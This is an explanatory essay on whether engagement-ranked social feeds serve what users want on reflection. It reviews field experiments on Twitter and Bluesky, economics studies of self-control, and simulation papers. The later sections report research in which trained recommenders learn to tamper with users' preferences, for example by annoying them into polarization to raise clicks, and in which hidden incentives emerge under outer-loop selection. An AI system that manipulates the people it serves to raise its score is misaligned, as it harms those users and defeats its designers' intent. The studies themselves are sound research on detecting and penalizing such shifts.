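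When a reader replied that companies spend billions on systems that keep people watching, Shah answered that this justified investigating but not drawing a conclusion. He found a different explanation of online hostility more convincing. People used to hear about the worst behaviour among thousands of opponents, and now they hear about the worst among hundreds of millions. That could happen without engagement-based ranking.

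Shah thought nobody knew whether feeds are harmful, and he wanted randomized trials and other studies to find out. His criticism therefore weakens the case that feeds manipulate people, but it does not show that people get what they want. Vendrov and Nixon conceded much of his criticism in their own 2021 note, and several large field experiments have appeared since then.

### Steering a feed by turning things down

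If people can choose what they watch, they should be able to train a feed by choosing carefully. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how far ahead they would have to think to do this. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. The reflective side decides whether to start an item, and the impulsive side determines how long the user stays with it. The algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will produce the most engagement.

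In one of Shirali's examples, a listener wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting and hard to turn off. If the listener always accepts those songs, the service has an incentive to keep playing them. To get calm music, the listener has to refuse the songs and give up the pleasure of hearing them.

Let a calm song be worth C to the reflective side and one of the singer's songs S, where C is larger than S. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much the listener cares about each recommendation relative to the one before it. Always accepting the singer is then worth S/(1 − γ) in total. Refusing once is worth nothing at that moment but reveals what the listener wants, and the calm music that follows is worth γC/(1 − γ). Refusing is better if γC is greater than S. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many recommendations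 ahead the listener takes into account. The listener refuses only if

H > C / (C − S)

The right-hand side is the critical horizon. With invented values of C = 10 and S = 8, it is 5 recommendations. It falls to 2 if S is 5 and rises to 10 if S is 9, so steering takes more foresight when the temptation is almost as good as the alternative. When S is 8, a listener who looks only three recommendations ahead will accept the singer every time, losing 2 points per song throughout the session. This listener looks like a contented fan to the service. The threshold applies to people whose tastes are too unusual to affect what the service plays by default. If enough similar listeners want calm music, they can get it without the sacrifice.

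Now suppose the service adds a "not interested" button that takes a little effort to press, which loses the listener 1 point. Without the button, the listener could send a message only by refusing the song, which lost them 8 points. With it, the listener can send the message and still accept some of the singer's songs. If those songs hold the listener for twice as long as calm ones, accepting more than half of them would leave them more profitable for the service than calm ones. Pressing the button and accepting half loses the listener 5 points on average, 1 for the effort and 4 for the songs refused, instead of 8.

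In general, let c be the cost of pressing the button and L the time a calm song holds the listener divided by the time one of the singer's does. The critical horizon becomes

(C − L × S + c) / (C − S)

In the example, this shortens the horizon from 5 recommendations to 3.5. The horizon approaches 3 as the effort approaches zero, and a button that took 4 or more points of effort would not help.

In Shirali's model, a listener who chooses freely and knows exactly what each song is worth can still end up with the less valuable music. Clicks are therefore poor evidence of what people would most like a feed to show them. The model also partly supports the defenders of feeds, because a patient enough user can get good recommendations from a company that optimizes only for engagement.

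Shirali has no data on how patient people are. The model probably makes steering look easier than it is, because it assumes that the algorithm fully knows users' strategies. A button also helps only if people press it. Cunningham and colleagues confirm the Netflix engineer's impression that controls often get little use, but add that when people use them, their choices agree well with surveys and measures of quality. Platforms can get more information from a few taps by predicting who else would have tapped, as X does for "not interested".

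### Would competition help?

People who trust users' choices might expect good feeds to drive out bad ones. Carvalho (2022) examined this in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* with a simulated society whose members repeatedly play a game with their contacts. In each game, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each, and if both defect, they get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Members tend to copy contacts who are doing better, and they try to replace contacts who defect with new ones the recommender suggests.

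Carvalho measures engagement by the number of replacements and the good of society by the final share of cooperators. These two goals conflict because people surrounded by cooperators don't want new contacts. Recommenders that Carvalho trained to maximize engagement left few cooperators in societies of every size except 30 members, where about half cooperated.

In the tests of competition, the society had 1,000 members, who could also switch recommenders by copying contacts who were doing better. Training recommenders for that many members would have taken too much computing, so Carvalho used simple rules instead. The "aligned" rule suggests random cooperators, and the "engagement" rule suggests random members of any kind. Members without a recommender choose from the contacts of the person they are dropping. The results are averages over 30 runs.

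| What members use at the start | Final share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| All use the engagement rule | 6% |
| All use the aligned rule | 52% |
| All do without a recommender | 0% |
| 90% engagement rule, 10% aligned rule | 47% |
| 90% no recommender, 10% aligned rule | 36% |
| 90% no recommender, 10% engagement rule | 0% |

The aligned rule spread from 10 percent of members to about 56 percent in the society the engagement rule had dominated. Competition helped because one of the competitors was already good for its users. When the only newcomer was the engagement rule, it did not spread and nobody ended up cooperating.

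There are reasons not to rely on this for real platforms. The engagement rule is a poor stand-in for a company's feed, since the society that mixed it with the aligned rule made nearly six times as many replacements as the society that used only the engagement rule. Members of Carvalho's societies also switch recommenders by seeing who is better off, which is hard to do on a real platform. Carvalho also warns that a recommender trained under competition might learn to treat people well until it dominated and then exploit them.

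If people do mostly get what they choose, a legal duty to align feeds would replace users' tastes with a regulator's. Without an agreed measure of alignment, nobody could tell whether a company had complied. Lawmakers could instead make choosing easier. Shirali's result is an argument for requiring simple controls that visibly work, and Carvalho's is perhaps an argument for making it easy to switch to a rival's feed. Someone persuaded by Shah would first want companies to let researchers run experiments. On this view, a risk-tier law loses little by leaving out most feeds.

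### Three disputes of fact

Some of the disagreement is about questions of value, such as whether a feed should serve its owner, its users or everyone it affects. The rest is about three questions that evidence could answer.

- **Do feeds show people what they would choose on reflection?** If they mostly do, the Netflix engineer is right and the broad case for misalignment loses its first premise. If they don't, there is still the matter of whether the company knows, which decides how much blame it deserves.
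- **Does training reward a system for changing its users?** Russell's argument depends on this. Kleinberg and colleagues' doesn't, and neither does the argument that owners are to blame.
- **Have feeds in fact changed what people believe and like?** A system might have a reason to change people and fail, or might change them through feedback without any reward for doing so. Shah's complaint was that people answered this question without data. Researchers have since tried to supply some, with audits of YouTube's recommendations and with experiments on real users' feeds.

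## Do feeds show people what they would choose on reflection?

Click data can't show whether people are glad to have seen what they clicked on. To find out, researchers need to ask users about the posts in their feed and in a second feed for comparison. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this for Twitter, now X, without the company's help.

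In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had picked for each person, and covered the page so that nobody saw them early. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order. Many took part more than once, so the study compares 1,730 pairs of feeds. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis beforehand, which made it harder to pick flattering results afterward.

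### Angrier tweets, and slightly happier customers

Twitter's ranking chose angrier and more hostile political tweets than the reverse-chronological feed did.

| Share of political tweets that | Reverse-chronological feed | Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| expressed hostility toward the author's political opponents | 38% | 46% |
| came from the reader's own political side | 48% | 50% |
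| came from the other side | 11% | 16% |

The last two rows are evidence against the popular idea that ranking keeps people in a "filter bubble" of agreement. Twitter's ranking showed people more tweets from the other political side, but the political tweets it selected made them think worse of that side. The tweets it selected also made readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, and a little happier.

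For each tweet, participants answered yes, no or indifferent when asked whether they wanted to see others like it. Tweets from Twitter's ranking scored 0.06 standard deviations higher than those from the reverse-chronological feed, but ranked political tweets scored 0.18 lower than chronological ones. If the scores followed a bell curve, the first difference would move an average tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and the second would move it to about the 43rd. Ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, which would move an average tweet to about the 68th percentile for anger.

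A reverse-chronological feed is harder to beat than the Netflix engineer's random suggestions, because users chose the accounts in it. Twitter's ranking narrowly beat it overall but lost to it on politics, so the ranking presumably did better on other subjects. Milli and colleagues find the narrow margin notable because the ranking has a large effect on how long people stay on Twitter. If time spent were a good measure of satisfaction, a large gain in time should have come with more than a slight gain in satisfaction. A ranked feed might also keep people longer just by never running out of tweets they find acceptable, which would be a real but modest benefit.

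The participants were younger than the Twitter users in a national election survey and more likely to be Democrats (56 percent versus 41 percent). They rated only the top of each feed, although the results were similar when Milli and colleagues counted five tweets instead of ten. Participants judged the tweets' hostility themselves, but labelling by the language model GPT-4 showed the same overall pattern.

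A more serious limit is that the study compares two feeds at one moment. If users have learned to write angrier tweets because the ranking rewards them, those tweets also appear in the reverse-chronological feed. The comparison would then understate how much anger the ranking has added to Twitter.

### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by the participants' own answers. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, scored each 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

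But the feed was less partisan mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile mostly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. The share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Milli and colleagues warn that such a feed could reinforce echo chambers.

They also found a way to reduce this problem. Each tweet can get only one of three answers, so many tie, and the software can break the ties by favouring tweets that don't attack political opponents. Suppose someone says yes to six tweets and is indifferent to eight. A ten-tweet feed has to include the six but can fill the other four places with the least hostile of the eight. This version matched stated preferences just as well, greatly reduced divisive content and avoided reinforcing echo chambers.

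The exercise was exploratory, and a real platform could do better or worse. A platform can choose from far more than 20 tweets, including polite ones from the other side, which may have been rare in a pool half chosen for engagement. But Milli and colleagues had everyone's actual answers, while a platform would have to predict nearly all of them, which is hard to do well.

### Living with a calmer feed

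In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady and colleagues (2026) had people use an alternative feed for eight weeks, which nobody in the Twitter study did. They ran the experiment on Bluesky, a network much like X that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. *Nature* accepted their plan before the experiment began, a format known as a registered report, and later published the referees' comments.

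They recruited 2,000 US citizens who used Bluesky and identified as Democrats or Republicans. In the weeks before and after the 2024 presidential election, each participant had one of three feeds, assigned at random:

- The reverse-chronological feed showed the newest posts first.
- The engagement-based feed favoured popular posts that resembled those the user had engaged with before.
- The "diversified extremity" feed also predicted engagement, but it lowered political posts that were toxic or came from people who posted more than five times a day, and raised constructive ones. Google software judged which posts were toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion.

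After the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57.3 percent more political posts than people with the reverse-chronological feed, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article from Brady's business school. The engagement feed also contained more moral outrage and toxic posts than either the reverse-chronological feed or the diversified feed.

The formula that Brady and colleagues published for the new algorithm penalizes political posts that are likely to be toxic, so the decline in toxic posts was largely built in. Kellogg Insight instead stresses that toxic posts declined even though nobody had told the algorithm to moderate content. One referee wrote that measuring what each feed contained sounded "almost like a manipulation check", a test of whether the software did what its designers intended. Brady and colleagues replied that moral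 or emotional posts, such as a shame-filled apology, need not be toxic, so nobody could be sure in advance that they would decline too.

The diversified feed showed slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement feed, although its formula favoured them. Even researchers with no advertisements to sell can therefore choose a formula that doesn't give them what they want. Brady and colleagues traced the shortfall to two causes. About a tenth of the posts that the software labelled constructive also expressed outrage, which the engagement feed promoted. The people who posted most often also tended to write both more constructively and more toxically than others, and the diversified feed limited their posts.

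Each week, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I enjoy using BlueSky for my daily social media activities." Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that, after the election, those with the diversified feed enjoyed the platform more than those with the engagement feed. This is evidence that people can avoid divisive posts without giving up enjoyment. Enjoyment was an exploratory outcome, but the conclusions held after Brady and colleagues corrected the exploratory results for the number of tests they had run.

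They also found no detectable difference in how often people logged in, and Brady told Kellogg Insight that people had not left the new feed out of boredom. The logins are weak evidence for that because the study required everyone to log in twice a day, whereas a company would want to know who came back without being asked.

The feeds also affected what participants believed about one another. Compared with people given the reverse-chronological feed, those given the engagement feed thought their own side disliked the other more. They also underestimated others' tolerance of toxic political posts, rating it about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale than the reverse-chronological group did. Brady suspects they saw the fights such posts start and mistook the angry replies for general disapproval.

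All three groups greatly overestimated how common toxic posts were on Bluesky. Before the election, people with the reverse-chronological feed overestimated the share by about 33 percentage points, and people with the engagement feed by about 29, even though that feed showed more of them. Kellogg Insight's statement that the engagement feed made people less accurate about social norms fits their beliefs about what others tolerate, but not about how common toxicity is. The feeds made no detectable difference to how extreme participants' own views were on six political issues.

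Of the 2,000 people who enrolled, 1,834 opened their assigned feed and 1,475 completed the study. Brady and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who took part in less than 75 percent of it, but lowered the threshold to 63 percent with the editor's approval. The results were similar at other thresholds. Bluesky's users lean left, and the site was growing very fast at the time, so the results may not apply to a larger, more settled network.

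### Whose clicks a feed follows

The Bluesky experiment also casts doubt on the idea that an engagement-ranked feed reflects each user's own behaviour. Hardly any participants liked, shared or commented on toxic posts, whichever feed they had. The posts reached them because other people had reacted. The software selected posts from outside participants' networks for their popularity across Bluesky. At their peak, toxic posts made up 15.8 percent of these, compared with 10.0 percent of posts from inside participants' networks.

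A feed that shows people what a small, noisy group reacts to can therefore depart from their revealed preferences as well as their stated ones. Commercial feeds may do this less, because they have much more data on each user than Brady and colleagues had. The researchers' measure also missed anyone who stopped to read a toxic post without reacting, which a commercial feed might count as engagement.

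Clicks also depend on where the software puts a post. Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, measured the effect of position in Reddit's largest politics community. Posts near the top of a feed get more comments, but they may be there because they were more interesting to begin with. To separate the two effects, Moehring reconstructed the scores that Reddit used to order posts. When one post's score barely passes another's, the two swap places even though neither has become noticeably more interesting. Moving from second place to first raised the number of comments a post received by 43.6 percent. A post that would have drawn 100 comments in second place would draw about 144 in first. Software that counted every comment as a sign of interest would therefore include about 44 that were due to the post's position.

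Moehring then used a model of users' choices to simulate a feed that maximized each person's comments. People who usually commented on articles from credible publishers kept doing so, while those who usually commented on articles from less credible publishers saw and discussed even more of them. This partly supports the defenders of feeds, because the simulated feed gave both groups more of what they already chose. The result also means an average across all users can hide a group whose feed is becoming much less credible.

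A feed that maximized engagement with credible publishers reduced total engagement by 5.0 percent. A compromise reduced it by only 2.0 percent and raised credible publishers' share of the average user's engagement by 6.8 percentage points. As on Bluesky, most of the improvement seems to have required only a fairly small loss of engagement. But these simulations count only comments. Advertisers, managers and lawmakers care about a publisher's credibility, though some readers might still prefer an unreliable site after thinking it over carefully.

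### Wanting to use the app less

People might like most of what a feed shows them and still wish they spent less time on it. This can happen in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Economists have looked for it in experiments with real money and limits on use.

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. They paid some participants to cut down for three weeks on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsing. Use fell by 39 percent during those weeks and stayed below the control group's after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly habit. Another group received an app that let them set their own daily time limits. Nobody paid them to set limits, but their use fell by 16 percent.

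The limits are good evidence of self-control problems because people without such problems have no reason to restrict their own future choices. Using an economic model fitted to these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. If that is about right, people would rather have spent nearly a third of their social media time, which companies count as engagement, on something else. The figure depends on the model, but the limits alone show that many people wanted to use their phones less than they did.

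Other people stay on a platform because everyone they know is there. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up an account for four weeks. If other students kept theirs, the average answer was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, figures that economists would normally take to show that people benefit from both platforms. But the average student would have paid $28 to have students at their university, themselves included, deactivate TikTok together, and $10 for Instagram.

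Much of what people seem to get from these platforms may therefore be relief from being left out. This weakens the argument that unhappy users would leave. It also gives another reason to doubt retention as a measure of welfare, because a student who opens TikTok every day but wishes it didn't exist counts the same in the company's figures as one who loves it.

These results show that use is an unreliable guide to what people want, but they don't show how much of the unwanted use comes from engagement-based ranking, because neither experiment varied how a feed was ranked. People might have trouble putting down a reverse-chronological feed too, and students might feel left out of any network their friends used. Meta's 2020 experiments, in which people spent less time on reverse-chronological feeds, suggest that ranking accounts for some of the use, but they don't show whether people regretted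 the time that ranking added.

### Stated preferences are also a proxy

Defenders of engagement can reply that surveys have faults too. People may claim higher tastes than they have, as the Netflix engineer suggested. A participant who answers a question about a tweet a few seconds after reading it has not reflected very deeply. People may also want things that are bad for everyone else. The echo chambers in Milli and colleagues' alternative feed show that a company could give users what they ask for and still harm political debate.

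All of this is true, but the claim that people give high-minded answers to look good doesn't fit the Twitter results very well. People trying to look good would presumably have rejected tweets that insulted their political opponents. But when users' answers determined the ranking, such tweets were about as common as before. Users mostly rejected opposing views and attacks on their own side, which is unflattering enough to make their answers seem honest.

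The economic experiments also don't rely on what people say. Someone who sets a time limit and keeps to it has revealed a preference, just as someone who scrolls for an hour has. The conflict is between two actions, one planned and one impulsive. Anyone who says the hour of scrolling shows what the person really wants is making a judgment about which action counts, and that judgment doesn't follow from the data.

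Milli and colleagues want platforms to keep using engagement, which is some evidence of what users value, but to interpret it with surveys. In earlier work, Milli, Belli and Hardt built a model to infer what different kinds of engagement mean while staying consistent with users' stated preferences. A company could find, for instance, that a reply is a good sign under a friend's holiday photo and a bad one under a political post. Clicks and surveys also tend to fail in different ways. People may click on impulse, or answer surveys carelessly or out of vanity, so posts that do well on both measures are a safer choice than posts that do well on only one.

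Engagement and survey answers together don't measure harm to people outside the feed. A user can enjoy a false and hateful post, share it, say in a survey that it was worthwhile and never regret it. Someone who objects to that post needs a reason other than the user's preferences, such as Korinek and Balwit's idea of social alignment.

### A test that could settle it

None of these experiments let people try two feeds and then choose between them. A better test would give each participant an engagement-ranked feed for a month and an alternative for another month, in random order and without labels. Researchers would ask about a sample of posts on the same day and again a week later, when any impulse had passed. Participants would be free to ignore the app, so their visits would be evidence of what they wanted. At the end, they would choose one feed to keep for the next few months, and researchers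 would offer them small payments to switch to measure how strongly they preferred it.

If most people kept the engagement feed and turned down the money, it would be hard to argue that such feeds neglect what their users want. If most kept the alternative but opened the app less often, engagement would be a poor proxy for users' welfare, and the company would be losing visits by serving them better. People might also choose the engagement feed but say each week that they wished they had used it less. More measurement wouldn't settle whether the choice or the regret should count.

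Some of the test would have to cover whole groups, such as all the students at a university, because Bursztyn and colleagues' results suggest that people may want something different when their friends change too. Group trials could also show whether people write different posts once a new ranking stops rewarding anger, which neither the Twitter study nor the Bluesky experiment could measure. Milli and colleagues' browser extension shows that outsiders can collect some of this evidence without a company's permission. But a desktop browser extension can't re-rank feeds in phone apps, so researchers would need the platforms' cooperation to test those.

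## Does training give a recommender a reason to change its users?

The Twitter and Bluesky experiments measured how well different feeds suit people. Russell worries that a feed could also raise its score by changing people until they suit the feed. Whether training rewards this depends largely on how far into the future its rewards extend. Several large platforms have tested recommenders trained on longer-term rewards. The evidence that such training would teach a recommender to change people comes from simulations, whose designers had to assume that people can be changed.

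### Better predictions or more predictable users

Suppose a company judges its recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that the recommender can score higher by predicting better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. If its own recommendations make users more predictable, that change is auto-induced distributional shift (ADS).

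Such a shift can change who uses the service. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract people with extreme views and put off moderates, which makes its audience easier to predict even though nobody has changed their mind. A shift can also change what each user likes. People tend to find a false story more believable after seeing it once (the illusory truth effect), and they may then click on more stories like it. Researchers who find that a platform's users have become more partisan need to know which of these happened, since the platform may only have lost its moderates.

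ADS can even be the purpose of a system. A device that warns drivers of collisions changes how they drive, so the collisions it predicted don't happen.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would raise the system's score. The incentive is "revealed" if the training method would lead a capable learner to pick up that behaviour, and "hidden" if it would not. A learner "pursues" the incentive if it behaves that way. Suppose teenagers' clicks are hard to predict. The recommender's accuracy would rise if teenagers left, so an incentive to drive them away is present. Training that only checks each prediction against the next click keeps this incentive hidden. If the company instead compares several recommenders after a month and keeps the most accurate, the incentive may be revealed. Even then, a recommender might not pursue it, because learning which posts drive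 teenagers away may be too hard.

People who say a feed can't be steering users because it only predicts the next click are claiming that the incentive to change them is hidden. They may be right, but that depends on the training method and could stop being true when engineers change it. Even if the incentive is hidden, a recommender can still change its users by accident.

### How a short-sighted learner can end up investing

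Krueger and colleagues built a small game to show how a hidden incentive can become visible in a learner's behavior. At each step, the learner cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating at the current step, but cooperating adds 1 to the next step's reward, whatever the learner does then. Steady cooperation earns 0 a step and steady defection earns −1/2, a difference of about 50 over 100 steps. If the learner weights the next step's reward at γ times the current one, cooperating is worth γ − 1/2 more than defecting, so it is better only when γ is above 1/2.

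In a feed, cooperating would mean showing users something that loses clicks today but makes them more profitable tomorrow, so it is the behaviour the designers want to prevent. They use myopic training, which sets γ to 0, and the learner should then always defect. With ordinary training, learners almost always defected.

The researchers then added an outer loop, a second layer of training that selects among learners. They used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and at intervals overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. When the population was large and the intervals short, many learners ended up cooperating, even though each still trained only on its immediate reward. A learner that happened to have cooperated for ten steps earned 0 on the tenth, while a steady defector earned −1/2, so the outer loop kept the cooperator.

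This can happen even if the outer loop selects after every step. For example, five learners might all cooperate and earn 0. One then switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. But when the first defector defects again, it earns −1/2, the lowest reward of the five. Soon both defectors earn −1/2 while the other three still earn 0, and the outer loop copies cooperators over the defectors.

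Even without an outer loop, a common algorithm called Q-learning, set to value only immediate rewards, learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. A learner that usually repeats its last choice mostly gets two of the table's four rewards, the 0 for continued cooperation and the −1/2 for continued defection, so cooperating looks better than it is. To get this result, the researchers gave each learner an artificial memory of losing by defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without this setup, Q-learning always defected.

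The paper also tests a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between separate copies of the game. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner takes its place, so the cooperating learner gains no advantage in the outer loop's selection. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, although with 10 learners and selection after every step, learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

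### A toy news service

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Users of that type then become more interested in the kind of article at the top, and they come back more or less often depending on how much they liked it.

The researchers ran 20 recommenders, each on its own copy of the service and starting with the same users. In half of the trials, an outer loop copied the more accurate recommenders over the less accurate ones every ten steps. This raised accuracy sooner, but it also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and increased the total change in their interests. After a few hundred steps, a service typically had only one type of user left.

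A more accurate recommender might shift users more for other reasons, so the researchers also compared systems at equal accuracy. Systems with the outer loop shifted users less than the others below 60 percent accuracy and more above it, which suggests that a recommender has to predict users fairly well before it can benefit from changing them. The 60 percent figure is specific to this simulation, and the overall pattern appeared only when the mix of users changed faster than their interests did.

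Context swapping failed here. It barely affected how fast or how far users shifted under the outer loop, and it slowed learning when there was no outer loop. This was probably because the copies soon had different users, so a recommender that suited one copy no longer suited the next. A company that rotated its ranking models among countries would have the same problem.

The paper calls the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality" and stresses that the simulated users change by design. The simulation therefore can't show that real feeds change anyone, but it does show that the same measure of success can produce quite different behaviour when engineers change only the training method.

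### Annoying users in order to polarize them

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies a recommender designed to look ahead. It is trained with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over a series of actions, and its reward is clicks. The paper defines user tampering as manipulating people's opinions through recommendations to get more engagement later. A system exploits tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences.

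In the simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It trains on five users. The "strong left" user, for example, initially clicks on 40 percent of left-wing posts and 10 percent of the others. Each post from the opposing side makes left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to 75 percent of them.

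The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed a left-wing user left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed the user's politics. It then showed mostly right-wing posts, although the user rarely clicked on them. For the second half, it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the user now clicked on more often. Right-wing users got the reverse. The centrist user, whom no post could polarize, got posts that suited the user's existing tastes.

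A much cruder recommender earned similar rewards. It picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had drawn the most clicks per post. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept arriving at the tampering strategy even though a nearly equal one was available. But the result is also mildly encouraging, because it suggests that a company could prevent tampering without losing much.

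Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually in a problem this small, but the versions that large platforms use have no such guarantee. They must also find whatever effects exist among millions of posts and people who are much harder to influence. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, long-horizon training reveals the incentive to change users if they can be shifted, but whether a commercial recommender would act on it remains open.

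### Forecasting a shift before it happens

A company could try to forecast these changes before it releases a recommender. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) propose a way to do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They train a model on records of the items that past recommenders offered and the ones users picked. The model estimates each user's current preferences and predicts the next choice. They then let a new recommender select items for the model, add the model's choice to the user's history, and repeat. This forecasts how the user's preferences would drift under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

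The forecast still has to be compared with something, so they define "safe shifts", changes in preference that they are willing to trust. Let x be an item the user picks, u the user's preferences by then, and u* the preferences the user would have had after a safe shift. All three are lists of numbers, and multiplying x by u gives the user's engagement with the item. The distance from the safe shift is the expected value of

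D = Σ (x·u − x·u*)

added up over every item the user picks. For instance, if someone's engagement with a conspiracy video is 0.8 but would have been 0.1 with the safe preferences, that video adds 0.7 to the distance.

The paper uses two versions of u*: the user's original preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with randomly chosen items, which the paper calls natural. Both are rough standards, because a random feed also influences people and a music service that taught a listener to love jazz would score badly on both. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless changes.

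The test used simulated users whose preferences are points on a circle. The users all start near the same point. At two spots on the circle, users choose more predictably and a recommender can get more engagement. The table gives the engagement each recommender achieved and how engaging the same items would have been to users with their original or natural preferences.

| Training | Actual engagement | With original preferences | With natural preferences |
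|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon training got 31 percent more engagement than myopic training, with items that would not have appealed to the same users at all at the start. Myopic training pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. Penalizing unsafe shifts largely solved the problem. The paper describes the penalized systems as having slightly lower engagement, but the penalty reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by about 30 percent. Facebook weakened its "bad for the world" model to avoid losing visits, so a company might well refuse to give up that much engagement.

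The forecasts were accurate enough to rank the recommenders, but they overrated the worst of them. The unpenalized long-horizon system's true total on the three measures was 6.33, while the forecasting model estimated 8.91. A company relying on such forecasts could tell which of two systems changes people more, but could underestimate by how much.

Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and that real settings may differ. They add that nobody had yet measured how often such manipulation happens in practice.

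### Which version of a person to serve

Before a preference shift can be called safe, someone has to decide which of a person's possible preferences should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines eight ways of deciding and finds faults in all of them. Russell also co-wrote this paper.

In one example, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes them at first, so the first one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores +100, so three in a row total +100. A reinforcement-learning recommender counts each reaction as it happens, so it will convert Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead.

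The table shows what a recommender would do under five of the eight rules.

| Whose judgment counts | If Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories | If he starts out believing them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment, over many steps | Shows them | Shows them |
| Bob at the end | Shows them | Shows them |
| Bob at the start | Doesn't show them | Shows them, even if he later loses interest |
| Bob at each moment, one step at a time | Doesn't show them | Shows them |
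| Every possible Bob must prefer it to doing nothing | Doesn't show them | Doesn't show them |

The last rule looks best in this example, but it often forbids every action. It would also stop an AI personal trainer from nudging a tired user to exercise, because the user objects while tired, even if they would be grateful once fitter. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept systems that do very little or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are legitimate.

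They also show that myopic training doesn't remove every reward for influencing people. A system that looks only one step ahead may promote clickbait, for example, because it ignores users' later distrust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon might also let a system learn to build addictive habits, which take time to increase engagement, so removing one harmful influence can introduce another.

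### When training is less short-sighted than it looks

Companies commonly train feeds to win brief engagement with the next item, according to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), so most feeds would seem to have little reason to change their users. However, some recommenders rank items individually by predicted long-term results. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube's 2016 system, which ranked videos by their expected effect on watch time for the whole session. Suppose the company shows the video with the highest prediction, records how the session goes, retrains the model on the new data, and repeats. If one video tends to put people in a frame of mind where later recommendations work better, the sessions that follow it will run longer. The model's prediction for that video then rises, and the system shows it more often, which affects the next round of training data too.

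The paper proves that this cycle is a standard reinforcement-learning procedure. If the predictions are accurate enough, it eventually produces the same recommendations as training that explicitly optimizes for future outcomes. By this argument, a system's real horizon is the longest horizon of any measure it predicts, so a feed that ranks by predicted return visits a week later has a horizon of at least a week. Carroll and colleagues note that accurate long-term predictions are hard to make, that users and content keep changing, and that later steps such as adding variety interfere with the ranking. They don't know how much these complications weaken the effect.

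Companies might also create an outer loop by choosing ranking systems for their effect on retention. *SWIM* (2026) describes a week-long test on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 400 million daily users. A new method for choosing the final list of videos raised time in the app by 0.351 percent and a measure of retention over the following week by 0.048 percent. A company that keeps whichever system retains more people, and builds the next one on it, does roughly what Krueger and colleagues' outer loop did with their 20 recommenders. This is an inference from a toy model, not a finding about Kuaishou.

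There are reasons to think this loop would be weak. A week-long test is too short to detect changes in taste that take months. A company that draws fresh groups of users for each test is also doing something like context swapping, because a new ranking system doesn't inherit the users it has already changed. The selection is also noisy. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows mathematically that when users differ, such tests don't always favour the system that would keep more people in the long run.

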